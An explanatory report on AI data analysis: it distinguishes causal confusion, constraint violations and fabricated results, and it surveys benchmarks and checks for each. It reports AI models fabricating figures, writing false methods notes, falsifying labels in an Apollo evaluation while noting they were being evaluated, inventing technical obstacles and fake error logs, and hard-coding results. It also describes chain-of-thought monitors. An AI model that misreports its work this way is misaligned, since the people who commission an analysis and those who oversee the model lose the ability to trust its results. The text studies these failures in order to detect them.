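Rejected orders include those that exceeded the agent's cash or holdings or broke a market rule. Astra has the lowest published rate on both measures, but Fable has the lowest when idle sessions are excluded. The three models' rates for market rules are then within 1.5 points of one another. This comparison is still rough because Astra may have stayed idle mainly under the strictest rules, and Kimi finished only 116 of its 150 sessions.

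Rejection rates were also higher when the prompt told agents to be aggressive rather than conservative, at 14.6% versus 3.2% for Astra, 13.7% versus 9.2% for Fable and 28.8% versus 9.0% for Kimi. However, the aggressive agents traded more, which alone raises the rate because idle sessions count as zero. They also faced different price paths.

Some rejections were hard to avoid because the standard prompt did not show how many shares the agent had bought that day, and the agent had no record of its earlier decisions. It could know that same-day resale was banned without knowing which shares the ban covered. Luo and colleagues ran a version with the missing figures, but too few pairs of sessions finished to show whether adding them reduced the rejections.

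## Telling an analytical error from a fabricated result

A wrong figure in a report can come from a poor analysis or from no analysis at all. Someone can repair a poor analysis by adding a variable or dropping some rows, but an invented figure leaves nothing to repair. The two can look identical on the page. A reader who has the execution log can usually tell them apart by asking four questions in order:

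1. Does the reported number come from executed work?
2. Did that work obey the conditions stated in the task?
3. Does the result support the claim made in the report?
4. Does the report describe the work truthfully?

To trace a number in the report, the reader first searches the log for an output that contains it, or for figures that give it by simple arithmetic. She then finds the code that produced the output and checks that it calculated the result from the user's data, because a model can also type a number into its code and have the code print it.

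Asking the questions in this order prevents a misdiagnosis. If the model never ran a regression, there is no point in asking whether the regression left out a confounder. If the work exists, the other three questions have to be answered separately, so a reader who finds a broken condition still has to check the claim and the description.

### One false sentence and four logs

Suppose the model writes in its report to the firm that "the programme cut sick days by 12% in 2024". This is false, because the programme made no difference to anyone. The model could have arrived at this sentence in at least four ways, each of which would leave a different log.

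**A regression that omits a confounder.** The model loads the 2024 file and runs a regression of sick days on joining, age and department. After adjustment for age and department, joiners take 0.84 fewer sick days, which is 12% of the non-joiners' average of 7. The file has no column for fitness, so the regression cannot adjust for it. The model uses only the 2024 records and describes its method accurately, but it commits causal confusion by presenting an association as an effect.

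**A regression that includes 2023 rows.** The model loads both years' files, runs the same regression on all the rows and writes in its methods note that it used both years. This is a constraint violation that the firm can see. It is also causal confusion, because pooling the two years does not control for fitness.

**No calculation.** The model opens the 2024 file, lists its columns and writes the report. The 12% is a fabrication.

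The code is the same as in the two-year regression, but the model wrote in its methods note that it had excluded the 2023 records. This is both a constraint violation and a false report. The 12% comes from a real calculation, but the exclusion is fabricated because no code performed it.

| Log | Number from executed work | Conditions obeyed | Causal claim supported | Work described truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
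| Regression without fitness | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both years, admitted | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No calculation | No | Nothing to check | No | No |
| Both years, 2023 "excluded" | Yes | No | No | No |

The remedies differ too. For the regression that omitted fitness, the firm could keep the number and reword the claim to say that joiners took 12% fewer sick days than colleagues of the same age and department. The two-year regression needs to be rerun on the right rows. A false methods note also gives the firm reason to doubt the report's other statements about how the model worked.

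### When a fabrication is also a deception

Whether a number or statement is fabricated depends on where it came from. Calling it deception also requires evidence that the model represented the claim as false when it made it. Suppose a model writes that it excluded the 2023 rows when it did not. This would be false but not deceptive if the model wrote it because an earlier plan to exclude them was still in the conversation, or because methods notes in its training text often contain such a sentence.

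A log can show that the model had information contradicting its report. Suppose the code printed "2023: 980 rows, 2024: 1,000 rows" just before the model wrote that it had used only 2024. The model then had the row counts available when it wrote the report. That isn't enough to show deception, because a model can have information available and not apply it, as Kruthof found with models that restated constraints correctly while breaking them. The evidence of deception would be much stronger if the model had also written, before answering, that the 2023 rows were still included but that it would tell the user otherwise.

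Such passages would appear in the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write before they reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors that see only a model's actions with monitors that also read this reasoning. According to OpenAI, actions alone are enough to expose highly destructive behaviour, but it can be hard to tell from them whether a mistake is honest or strategic. For example, code that lacks a date filter looks the same whether the model forgot the filter or left it out deliberately.

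A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence of honesty, and it may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what it wrote there. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

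Experiments can provide evidence that no single log contains. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave a near-final version of Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo then ran Astra another 20,000 times with prompts explaining that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. It found no false labels, though the original rate would have produced about 34. Astra could therefore label the data correctly, and whether it did so depended partly on what the prompt said was at stake. When asked follow-up questions, Astra also sometimes repeated a false claim to a human or withheld a correction.

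This is better evidence of deception than a false label alone, but it is not conclusive, since a warning about harm might just make a model work more carefully. Astra's low rate is also hard to interpret because its chain of thought mentioned being under evaluation in 41% or 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo does not treat the model's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment.

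### Differences between identical groups

In *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, the mathematician Adam Kucharski tested Microsoft's Copilot on two identical sets of survey responses. He generated 2,000 responses about emotions, labelled them "UK", made a copy labelled "US" and shuffled the two sets together. Copilot reported that the countries differed mainly in tone, intensity and wording style.

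He then took 200 simulated statements about career aspirations and copied them under five country labels. Copilot again described national differences. When he asked for a deeper analysis, it ran a keyword count, which gave the same result for every country. It then produced a more detailed breakdown in which Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts and Americans were 1.5 times as focused on business as the French.

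The correct ratio in each comparison is exactly 1, so the numbers are certainly wrong, but Copilot did not necessarily invent them. A faulty calculation could also produce a ratio of 3. For example, a program that read only the first 100 of the 1,000 shuffled statements would have about 20 per country, and could easily find three artists in one group and one in another. Still, the only calculation Kucharski describes found no difference, and Copilot reported differences after it. The Decoder's *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* calls the percentages completely fabricated. That is the most likely explanation, but we would need to see the code behind the breakdown, if there was any, to be sure.

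The findings match familiar national stereotypes, and Kucharski suggests that the model drew on these instead of the responses. Stereotypes may not be the whole explanation, because Frailey (2026), in *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, repeated the experiment with the real country names replaced and still got differences. Asking how groups differ may be enough to prompt a list of differences.

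Reasoning modes did better when The Decoder repeated the careers test. Copilot on its automatic setting and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered with stereotypes, adding quotations that made it look as if they had read the file. ChatGPT Instant and Claude Opus 4.7 switched to extended reasoning on their own, wrote Python code and spotted the duplicates. Copilot and Gemini also spotted them once the tester selected their reasoning models.

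A program can easily find exact duplicates, but in a real survey, British and American respondents might express the same views in different words, which a word count would not show. Kucharski notes that a model can instead classify the responses one at a time, but its classifications may then be inconsistent because it never processes the whole dataset at once. He also passes on reports that Claude identified his data as fake but miscounted the statements in one run, and hallucinated in another when the prompt gave it the role of a statistics expert. A model that runs code can therefore still describe the data incorrectly.

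### Questions that the files can no longer answer

*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the data needed for an answer are missing. The researchers started with answerable questions about spreadsheets and CSV files, then altered the files to produce 2,340 new test cases. In 1,205 of these, the change made the question unanswerable, for example by deleting a column or adding a contradictory record. In the other 1,135, the data looked different but the right answer stayed the same. Ten experts reviewed the candidate cases and rejected about 14% of them.

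The design rests on a simple model of analysis. At each step k, let F_k be 1 if the files contain sound evidence for the step and 0 if they do not, and let R_k be 1 if the model reasons correctly from that evidence. The model can reach the right answer only if

F₁R₁ × F₂R₂ × … × F_K R_K = 1.

Deleting a necessary column sets one F to 0, so the product stays 0 regardless of skill. The correct response is to state what is missing and either refuse or ask for clarification.

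A full refusal with the right reason scored 1. A response that recognised the problem but still gave a speculative answer scored 0.5, and anything else scored 0. The reliability score is the average. The last column concerns the answerable cases. It gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong after an alteration that should have made no difference:

| Model | Full refusals, mostly spreadsheets | Full refusals, mostly CSV files | Reliability score | Correct answers lost after harmless changes |
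|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 20.1% | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 9.6% | 13.4% | 14.9% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.0% | 6.7% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.8% | 9.6% | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.6% | 6.7% | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.3% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 6.0% | 16.8% |

Models noticed missing information much more often than contradictory information. The reliability score was 16.5% when Shi and colleagues deleted information and 0.5% when they introduced a conflict. Of the failures analyzed on the set made up mostly of spreadsheets, 74.8% were silent, meaning the model gave an unsupported answer without indicating a problem.

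The strict scoring counts both empty answers and refusals for the wrong reason as failures. Prompts that alerted models to the possible alterations improved scores significantly, though they remained low, so part of the problem is the models' default behavior. The eight models tested do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

When a model fails to refuse, the error can still be one of several kinds. Shi and colleagues describe ten failures in detail, and the four questions sort them as follows. This sorting treats a question that names a quantity to measure as stating a condition. That choice is debatable, because some readers would call substituting another quantity an ordinary mistake.

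| Where the answer first fails | Model | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Number from executed work | Qwen3.6 27B | Reported that 0 people appeared on two lists when one list was missing |
| Conditions obeyed | Gemini 3 Pro | Averaged four partial scores to replace a missing total score |
| Conditions obeyed | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Divided completed tasks by submitted tasks instead of by the target |
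| Conditions obeyed | GPT-5.5 | Grouped employees by month of hiring instead of by month of record |
| Conditions obeyed | Qwen3.7-Max | Listed battery types when asked for battery brands |
| Claim supported | GPT-5.5 | Picked one of two different columns headed "Total Score" |
| Claim supported | Qwen3.7-Max | Picked one of two different columns headed "Your Age" |
| Claim supported | GLM-5.2 | Fitted a regression to contradictory readings from the same moment |
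| Claim supported | Claude Sonnet 5 | Added together two contradictory quantities for the same product |
| Claim supported | Gemini 3 Pro | Averaged 20 transaction amounts for 21 suppliers without saying so |

Only the zero from Qwen3.6 27B did not come from a calculation. The model detected that one of the two files was missing, then wrote code that printed an overlap of 0 if the second file did not exist. The log therefore contains executed code and the reported number, but the model had written that number into the code. With both files present, the overlap was 30 people.

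The substitutions use real data but can be just as misleading. Gemini averaged the four partial scores because their scale fit the definition of high performance. The total it invented gave an average of 3.16 and classed 16% of staff as high performers. The case with two "Total Score" columns, one of them genuine, came from the same workbook. Those columns gave averages of 3.93 and 3.96 and classed 58% and 70% of staff as high performers.

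Some of these answers also fail the test of truthful description. Qwen3.7-Max presented battery types as brands, though the file contained no brands. GPT-5.5, by contrast, wrote in its answer that it had taken the month from the hiring date, so a careful reader could see that it had answered a different question.

In the unsupported-claim cases, the model had either more than one defensible figure or an incomplete one, and reported a single answer as final. Claude Sonnet 5 reported 1,176 range hoods, although the total was either 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which of the two entries was right. Gemini's average of 20 amounts is the mildest failure in the table. Many analysts would calculate the same average but note the missing supplier.

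Shi and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate different alterations and models, so one invented number in ten cannot be used to estimate how common fabrication is. Their breakdown of the failures on the mostly spreadsheet set does not give a fabrication rate either, because they assigned each failure to a stage of analysis by the alteration they had made, and an alteration such as a deleted column can lead to either an invented number or a calculation on the wrong column. The high failure rates in TrustDABench are therefore rates of unsupported answers, and many of those answers may come from real calculations.

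### Inventing an obstacle when instructions conflict

Fabrication can also result from instructions that leave a model no honest reply. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, studied this with simulated bank agents built on GPT-4o, an old model. Each agent had to help the customer, stay in its role and keep its rules secret, while a separate program blocked the action the customer wanted. A second model played the customer, who grew increasingly frustrated.

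The researchers removed the agent's honest options one at a time. While it could still share the data it held, drop its role or send the customer elsewhere, they recorded no fabrications in 360 turns. After they removed the data and penalised the agent for dropping its role, it began to invent technical obstacles. In one reply, it blamed a slow hand-off between the customer records and a billing module, although its only information about either came from a single records screen. Fabrications appeared in six of eight 60-turn sessions, with between 1 and 30 affected turns in each of the six.

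Rodríguez and colleagues call this behaviour spontaneous, but it followed a stepwise increase in pressure on the agent that included permission to give plausible explanations and hints about what to say. The count also depends on what their detector treated as fabrication. At an earlier stage with an official count of zero, the agent already cited "audit restrictions" that were not in its instructions. The study is better evidence that an agent may make up a reply when no honest one is permitted than that agents do so unprompted.

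An analysis task can create the same bind by accident. Suppose a firm's template requires a percentage in every cell and its instructions forbid any mention of data problems. If one department's file is missing, no honest entry satisfies both rules. The agents that used the original papers' numbers to fill gaps in their reproductions of social science findings faced a milder version of this pressure.

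### What developers measure

OpenAI reports two measures that bear directly on fabricated work. Coding Deception is the rate at which a model's final response to a coding task misrepresents what happened, including false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification or background work. In Broken Search Tool, the task would normally require a search but the search tool is unavailable, and the measure is how often the final message fails to acknowledge this. These are the ratios between the older and newer models' failure rates at the highest reasoning setting:

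| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Deception | 4 times | Nearly 8 times | More than 3 times |
| Broken Search Tool | 10 times | Nearly 16 times | Nearly 3 times |

The comparisons for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna use slightly updated versions of the tests. All the ratios favour the newer models, but a ratio does not show how common a failure is. A tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports and left out the standard instructions that discourage them, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

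By the definitions used here, Coding Deception measures false reports, including fabricated steps. Despite its name, it does not require evidence that the model represented its statement as false. Broken Search Tool is a narrower measure, in which a model fails if it answers correctly from memory without mentioning the failed search, even though it may have invented nothing.

Anthropic has measured what it calls input hallucination with prompts that request a tool the model does not have and prompts that refer to missing context, such as an attachment the user forgot to include. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% on the unavailable-tool prompts, a result from Anthropic that the outlet could not independently verify. Claude Opus 4.7 is also older than Claude Opus 5.5. A missing attachment is probably easier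 to notice than a contradiction deep in a spreadsheet, which the models in TrustDABench almost never reported.

### Where the test is hard to apply

Many assistants give the user an answer without a log. A number with no log is best described as "untraced", because the lack of a log is not evidence that the model made the number up. Repeating the analysis can help. If the firm runs an obvious regression on its 2024 file and also gets 12%, the model probably ran one too, though it might have guessed well. A different result might only mean that the model chose other rows or variables. Fabrication becomes more likely if no reasonable analysis of the file gives anything near 12%.

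Only a record written by the computer that ran the code can show whether an error occurred. A model's own messages are not enough, because they can imitate a log. In the incident that led to the bank study, an agent replied to a user's threat with three Python-style error messages that included memory addresses. No system had produced the messages, and the agent resumed normal service when the user changed approach.

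Fabrication is harder to recognise when the data are simulated, because the log contains a real calculation. Suppose the firm's personnel file fails to load. The model writes code that generates 1,000 imaginary employees, with sick days set 12% lower for those who join the programme, runs a regression on them and reports that the programme cut sick days by 12%. Tracing that figure back to the data leads to values the model chose, and the regression only recovered the 12% the model had put in. If the model presents this as a finding about the firm, it has fabricated the contents of the missing file.

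Whether a result counts as fabricated depends on what the model discloses. If it states in the report that the file failed to load and that the figures only demonstrate the method, it has fabricated nothing, although the firm still has no answer. If the data is labelled "simulated data" in a code comment but not in the report, the log shows that the model had the relevant information when it wrote the report. As with the 2023 rows, this is evidence of deception but does not prove it.

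A single file can also mix real and simulated records. In one of their harmless alterations, Shi and colleagues added rows that the table labeled as summaries, samples, simulations, checks or controls. This caused more errors than any of the other eleven alterations for every model they tested. An average that includes a few such rows still comes from the user's own file, so it is an ordinary analytical mistake unless the task required the model to exclude them.

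A model can also invent the assumption behind a causal claim. Suppose the report includes the sentence "Because the firm allocated places by lottery, the difference of 12% is the effect of the programme," but nobody told the model about a lottery. The premise is fabricated, even though the number may be real and the inference would be reasonable if the lottery had taken place. A reader who checks only the number and the logic will miss this, so the tracing has to cover statements of fact as well as figures. In CausalDS, Claude Opus 4.8 made this kind of error when it defended an unsupported identification claim by citing a linear relationship that was not in the story.

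Whether an assumption counts as fabrication depends on how the model words it. A model that writes "If the firm allocated places by lottery, the difference is a fair estimate of the effect" has fabricated nothing, and the firm can check the condition. If the model relies on the assumption without stating it, the error is causal confusion, and the reader has to work out which assumption the conclusion needs.

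## Choosing checks for a model's analysis

No single check catches causal confusion, constraint violations and fabrication. A program can confirm that every row dates from 2024, but it can't determine whether exercise caused a difference in sick days. Anyone who commissions an analysis from a model therefore needs several checks and has to know what each one misses. Many of the published tests of these checks used coding or other related tasks, so the evidence for data analysis is often indirect.

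### Running code

The simplest safeguard is to make the model compute its answer by running code on the data file, and to keep the execution log. The research organisation Mathematica tested how much this helps, using 35 questions about American Community Survey records (Dotter and Shao, 2026, *Trusting your LLM*). Some questions were about descriptive figures and others about causal effects. In one condition, models had neither the data nor the ability to run code, and in the other they wrote and ran Python on the records.

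Without data, the models often made errors large enough to change a decision, and this condition mainly showed whether a model had memorised the answers. With code, accuracy rose substantially. *Trusting your LLM*, Mathematica's summary for decision-makers (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026), reports that ChatGPT 5.1 scored 100% on the causal inference tasks but not on population estimates. Across models, accuracy ranged from 75% to 92% on descriptive tasks and varied more on causal tasks.

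Population estimates are easy to get wrong because they depend on survey weights. Suppose a survey interviews 100 people in each of two regions, one with 900,000 residents and the other with 100,000. It finds that 10% lack health insurance in the larger region and 30% in the smaller one. The plain average is 20%, but the estimate for the population is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. Code that omits the weights runs without an error message and prints 20%, which is computed from real data.

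Even if all 35 questions had been causal, the perfect causal score would be compatible with a true error rate of about 8%, since 0.918³⁵ ≈ 0.05. The score also counts matches with a validated estimate, so it does not measure whether the model would decline a question that can't be answered from the survey.

Correct code can still estimate the wrong quantity. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) scores identification and estimation separately for this reason. A model might choose the right instrument and then control for a variable that the treatment has changed, such as blood pressure in the example of the 2,000 patients. In CausalPitfalls, using code raised the stronger models' scores, but those scores were still low.

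### Asking for the causal argument first

A second safeguard is to ask for the causal argument before any number. The user asks the model to name the action, the outcome and the comparison, draw the causal graph, list its assumptions and decide whether the effect is identifiable. The user also tells the model that "no estimate" is an acceptable answer. A person reads the argument before the model continues.

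Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested a much lighter version of this on GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The six scenarios described firms that had adopted generative AI. In one, the time needed to write reports fell by 40%, but the firm had also changed its workflows. When the prompt asked the models to examine causal relationships, between 91.7% and 100% of each model's answers named a specific obstacle to a causal reading. When it asked for management advice on the same figures, only 6.7% to 18.3% did. Okumura then added one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The share rose to between 73.3% and 100%.

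Nearly all the cautious advice came from the one scenario where the user asked how to judge the matter. In the other five, where the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. This is a reason to ask "how should we judge these figures?" rather than "how should we present this proposal?". However, each scenario had only one practical wording, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the result.

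Caution was the right response in all six scenarios, so the experiment could not detect whether a model would give the same warning about a sound trial. Answers also earned credit for naming a confounder even if they left the recommendation in place. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers, and Okumura checked 50 of them by hand, all written by Claude Opus 4.7.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) avoids the first weakness by pairing tasks in which an agent should act with tasks in which it should not. The firm could build such a pair from its own file by adding to one copy of the request that places were allocated by lottery. A model that gives the same warning for both copies has not used the information about the lottery. *AgentAbstain* also notes that a reason to abstain may appear only after the agent starts using its tools, so the model must still be able to abstain after it has inspected the data.

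Someone still has to check the graph. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models whether one named variable directly causes another. The pairs came from six published causal graphs, and the models were given no data. They wrongly drew a direct arrow for 40.0% of pairs with only an indirect link, 36.0% of pairs whose arrow runs the other way, and 28.2% of other pairs without that arrow. In the first two groups, the models stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for more than 80% of these wrong answers. Some of the disputed arrows may be defensible, because each published graph reflects its makers' choices.

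An unnecessary arrow in a causal graph often just makes the analysis more cautious, but a reversed arrow can do more damage by making a consequence of the treatment look like a confounder, which the model will then adjust for.

Once a person has approved the graph, a program, rather than the model, can decide whether the effect is identifiable. Agents failed most often at this step in CausalDS.

### Leaving causal claims to algorithms and people

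*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter division of labour. It presents causal-learn+, an online platform for causal discovery, or inferring a causal graph from data. Agents summarise the data, explain each method's assumptions, suggest a method and help to interpret the output, but they may not supply arrows or constraints. A formal algorithm computes the graph, and the user approves every choice that affects it.

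Their argument depends on being able to tell where a conclusion came from. Suppose a model adds an arrow from exercise to sick days because many articles report that link, and an algorithm builds the rest of the causal graph around it. Nobody can later tell how much of the result came from the firm's records. Small adjustments can also obscure the source of a result, such as when an agent drops a variable or lowers a threshold until the algorithm reports a hidden cause. The platform is meant to keep the agent's suggestions, the user's choices and the algorithm's output separate, and to let the user undo any step that an agent supported.

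However, the analysis loses the model's background knowledge, such as the link between fitness and sick leave, unless a user supplies it. An algorithm may also be unable to determine the direction of an arrow. Some methods do this by looking for asymmetries in the random disturbances, but the disturbances in Emadi's two models are normally distributed, so there is no asymmetry to find. The algorithm then returns a set of possible graphs, and a person has to know enough to choose among them. Approval also takes time, and a user who doesn't understand the choices may accept them all.

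The evidence for the platform is one case study, which used 50 questionnaire items on personality and nearly 20,000 sets of responses. The algorithm grouped many of the items under hidden variables that roughly matched five familiar traits. The study illustrates the workflow but does not compare it with one in which agents supply the causal arrows, and Zheng and colleagues leave such benchmarks to future work. In Deb and colleagues' test, a standard algorithm outperformed two older models, which gives the proposal some indirect support, though the algorithm's graphs were far from complete.

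### Checking conditions by program

A program can enforce many stated conditions exactly. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program unless a condition holds. These four cover the firm's date range, a ban on using the department variable, and the budget for projects A, B and C:

```python
assert len(rows) > 0
assert (rows["date"].dt.year == 2024).all()
assert "department" not in regression_columns
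assert a + b + c == 100 and a <= 40 and c >= 20
```

`rows` must be the table passed to the regression. The first line is necessary because the second also passes on an empty table, where no row breaks the rule. The firm should run the assertions outside the agent's control, since an agent that can edit its script can also delete them.

Each assertion tests a narrow statement. The date check passes a 2024 record that contains a field for the previous year's sick days. The column check misses a copy of the department variable named `dept_code`, as well as a stand-in such as the name of each employee's manager. Where possible, the firm should remove forbidden data, such as the 2023 file, before the model starts, so that the model cannot load it by mistake.

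*ContextCov* (2026) tested automatic checks on coding agents, whose instruction files contain rules about how to work. Agents complied with 67.0% of the rules without feedback, 88.3% when a program intercepted violations as they worked, and 50.3% when a language model criticised their work instead. The same kind of program intercepted violations and measured compliance, so the improvement is in how often agents passed the checks. The figures would not show whether a check misstated a rule.

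Developers often leave such checks out. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined 5,017 constraints in programs that call language models and found that the programs enforced 78% of them. But 67% of the constraints placed in the prompt had no later check. Code could have checked 268 of these unchecked constraints, such as limits on the length of a list.

Other conditions cannot be tested with an assertion, such as whether a covering note overstates the certainty of the returns, whether a comparison group is sensible, or whether a report is fair to the staff it describes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) recommends separating rules that a machine can decide from those that need judgement, and sending each kind to a suitable checker. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), 104 of 234 hard constraints on research proposals contained a number that a program could test. The paper's checkers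 did not count restating a cap as evidence of complying with it.

### Repeating the analysis

Running the same analysis several times shows whether the result depends on choices the model happened to make. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that outputs differed even between runs with the same settings. It recommends many runs with models from at least two providers, though it tested only one task on one dataset.

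In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran a much larger test, with 4,946 analyses by agents built on four models. The three datasets covered red cards in football, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and television news and political views in the United States. Agents working on the same dataset were given the same hypothesis and the same quantity to estimate. Their estimates for television news still ranged from negative to positive because they chose different control variables, regression methods and ways of combining survey years.

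The prompt also shifted the results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt strongly encouraged a search for confirmation than when it called the hypothesis implausible. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) likewise found that agents assigned opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. A user should therefore fix a neutral prompt and the number of runs in advance, then report every result, so that repeated runs don't just provide more results to choose from.

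Agreement between runs does not show that they are right. Suppose each run's estimate equals the true effect plus a shared error b and a separate random error with standard deviation s. The expected squared error of the average over n runs is

b² + s²/n.

At the firm, the true effect is zero and the observed gap is minus 3, so the bias b is minus 3. If the standard deviation across runs, s, is 0.5, the expected squared error is 9.25 for one run and 9.0025 for the average of a hundred. Averaging reduces the random error but not the error from confounding. Repeating the analysis can also fail to expose a fabrication if every run draws on the same stereotype.

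In their test of causal arrows, Kumar and colleagues compared agreement across five prompts with other signs of a model's confidence. They measured how often a correct answer received more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For the larger models, agreement scored 0.772, compared with 0.582 for confidence calculated from the models' internal scores and 0.448 for the confidence the models stated.

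The advantage of agreement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.1875), but the test had little chance of detecting an advantage. With only six graphs, the smallest p-value it can give is 2/2⁶ = 0.03125, even if one method wins on every graph. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, and four sources of confidence make six pairs. If the correction covered those six pairs, the smallest possible adjusted p-value was 6 × 0.03125 = 0.1875, so no result on six graphs could have reached significance. The study therefore doesn't establish the advantage, but it gives little reason to doubt it.

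Keeping only the arrows with enough agreement across prompts also helped just modestly, raising the share that matched the published graphs from 25.0% to 33.1%. The models had no data, so this test covers agreement about remembered causes, not about estimates computed from a data file.

### Review by the same or another model

Unlike an assertion, a reviewing model can read the code and the report together. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether the reviewer should start in a fresh session, using 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with five planted errors in each. The same model had an F1 score of 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a fresh session and 27.1% when it reviewed it once in the original session, a difference that was not significant. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. The results are stronger evidence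 against repeating a review in the same session than for starting a fresh one. ACED's memory test suggested that history can be useful to the model doing the analysis.

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reused the material to compare pairs of reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64, a difference that was significant after correction. But on the 29 pieces with complete results, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, so the experiment doesn't show that the mixed pair beat the Claude pair because it combined two models.

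The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude's review found 56 and GPT-5.4's found 64. If the misses had been independent, the pair would have found about

150 × [1 − (94/150) × (86/150)] ≈ 96

errors, 11 more than it did. Both models missed 65. Their reviews also contained many findings that matched no planted error, though some of these may have been real defects. Song's work is a pair of preprints by a single author, with automatic matching of findings to errors and no data analyses among the material.

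In a case closer to the firm's, Bertran and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full transcript of each analysis, including code and outputs, and asked it to judge whether the work was valid. It accepted 67% of the analyses. Among those it rejected, some contained hallucinated results and others estimated the wrong quantity. It rejected over half of the analyses whose prompts encouraged a search for confirmation, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. Excluding the rejected analyses reduced the prompt's influence but didn't eliminate it, and the remaining analyses still disagreed.

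Bertran and colleagues call the evaluation of such auditors an open question. A pass rate does not show how many sound analyses the auditor rejected or how many faulty ones it passed. The auditor was also one of the four models under review, and its analyses had the lowest rejection rate, at 18%. This may be because it was the best analyst of the four or because it favoured analyses like its own.

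These results suggest that the reviewer should start in a fresh session and receive the request, the code, the execution log and the report. It needs the request because it cannot notice a broken condition that it has never seen. It is better to leave out the analyst's explanations, since the trading agents' reasons led Claude Fable 5.1 to approve more faulty orders in ReguSim. The reviewer should point to the line or output behind its objections so that a person can check each one. The reviewer's approval is weak evidence, because in *ContextCov* the agents that had received a model's criticism solved the fewest tasks, even though a model critic approved their final work most often.

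### Matching checks to errors

In this table, "tested" means a study measured the effect, possibly on a related task such as coding. "Reasoned" means the entry is based only on how the check works.

| Check | Causal confusion | Constraint violation | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run code on the file | Helps stronger models somewhat (tested) | Helps only if the code applies the condition (reasoned) | Replaces many wrong guesses with computed figures (tested) |
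| Ask for the graph and assumptions first, and allow abstention | Brings out more caution (tested) and may prevent unsupported estimates (reasoned) | Catches it only if the plan reveals it (reasoned) | Exposes invented assumptions to a reader (reasoned) |
| Leave the graph to algorithms and people | Keeps the model's guesses out of the graph (reasoned) | Shows the user which data the agent wants to drop (reasoned) | Keeps invented causal links out of the graph (reasoned) |
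| Check conditions by program | Misses it (reasoned) | Catches it where code can decide the condition (tested) | Misses most of it (reasoned) |
| Repeat the analysis | Reveals results that depend on method (tested) but misses a shared error (reasoned) | Misses a violation that every run commits (reasoned) | Reveals invented figures that change between runs (reasoned) |
| Have a model review the work | Rejects some estimates of the wrong quantity (tested) | Unreliable, and lowered compliance among coding agents (tested) | Rejects some invented results when given the log (tested) |
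| Trace each figure to the log | Misses it (reasoned) | Shows which rows and columns the code used (reasoned) | Catches figures that no code produced (reasoned) |
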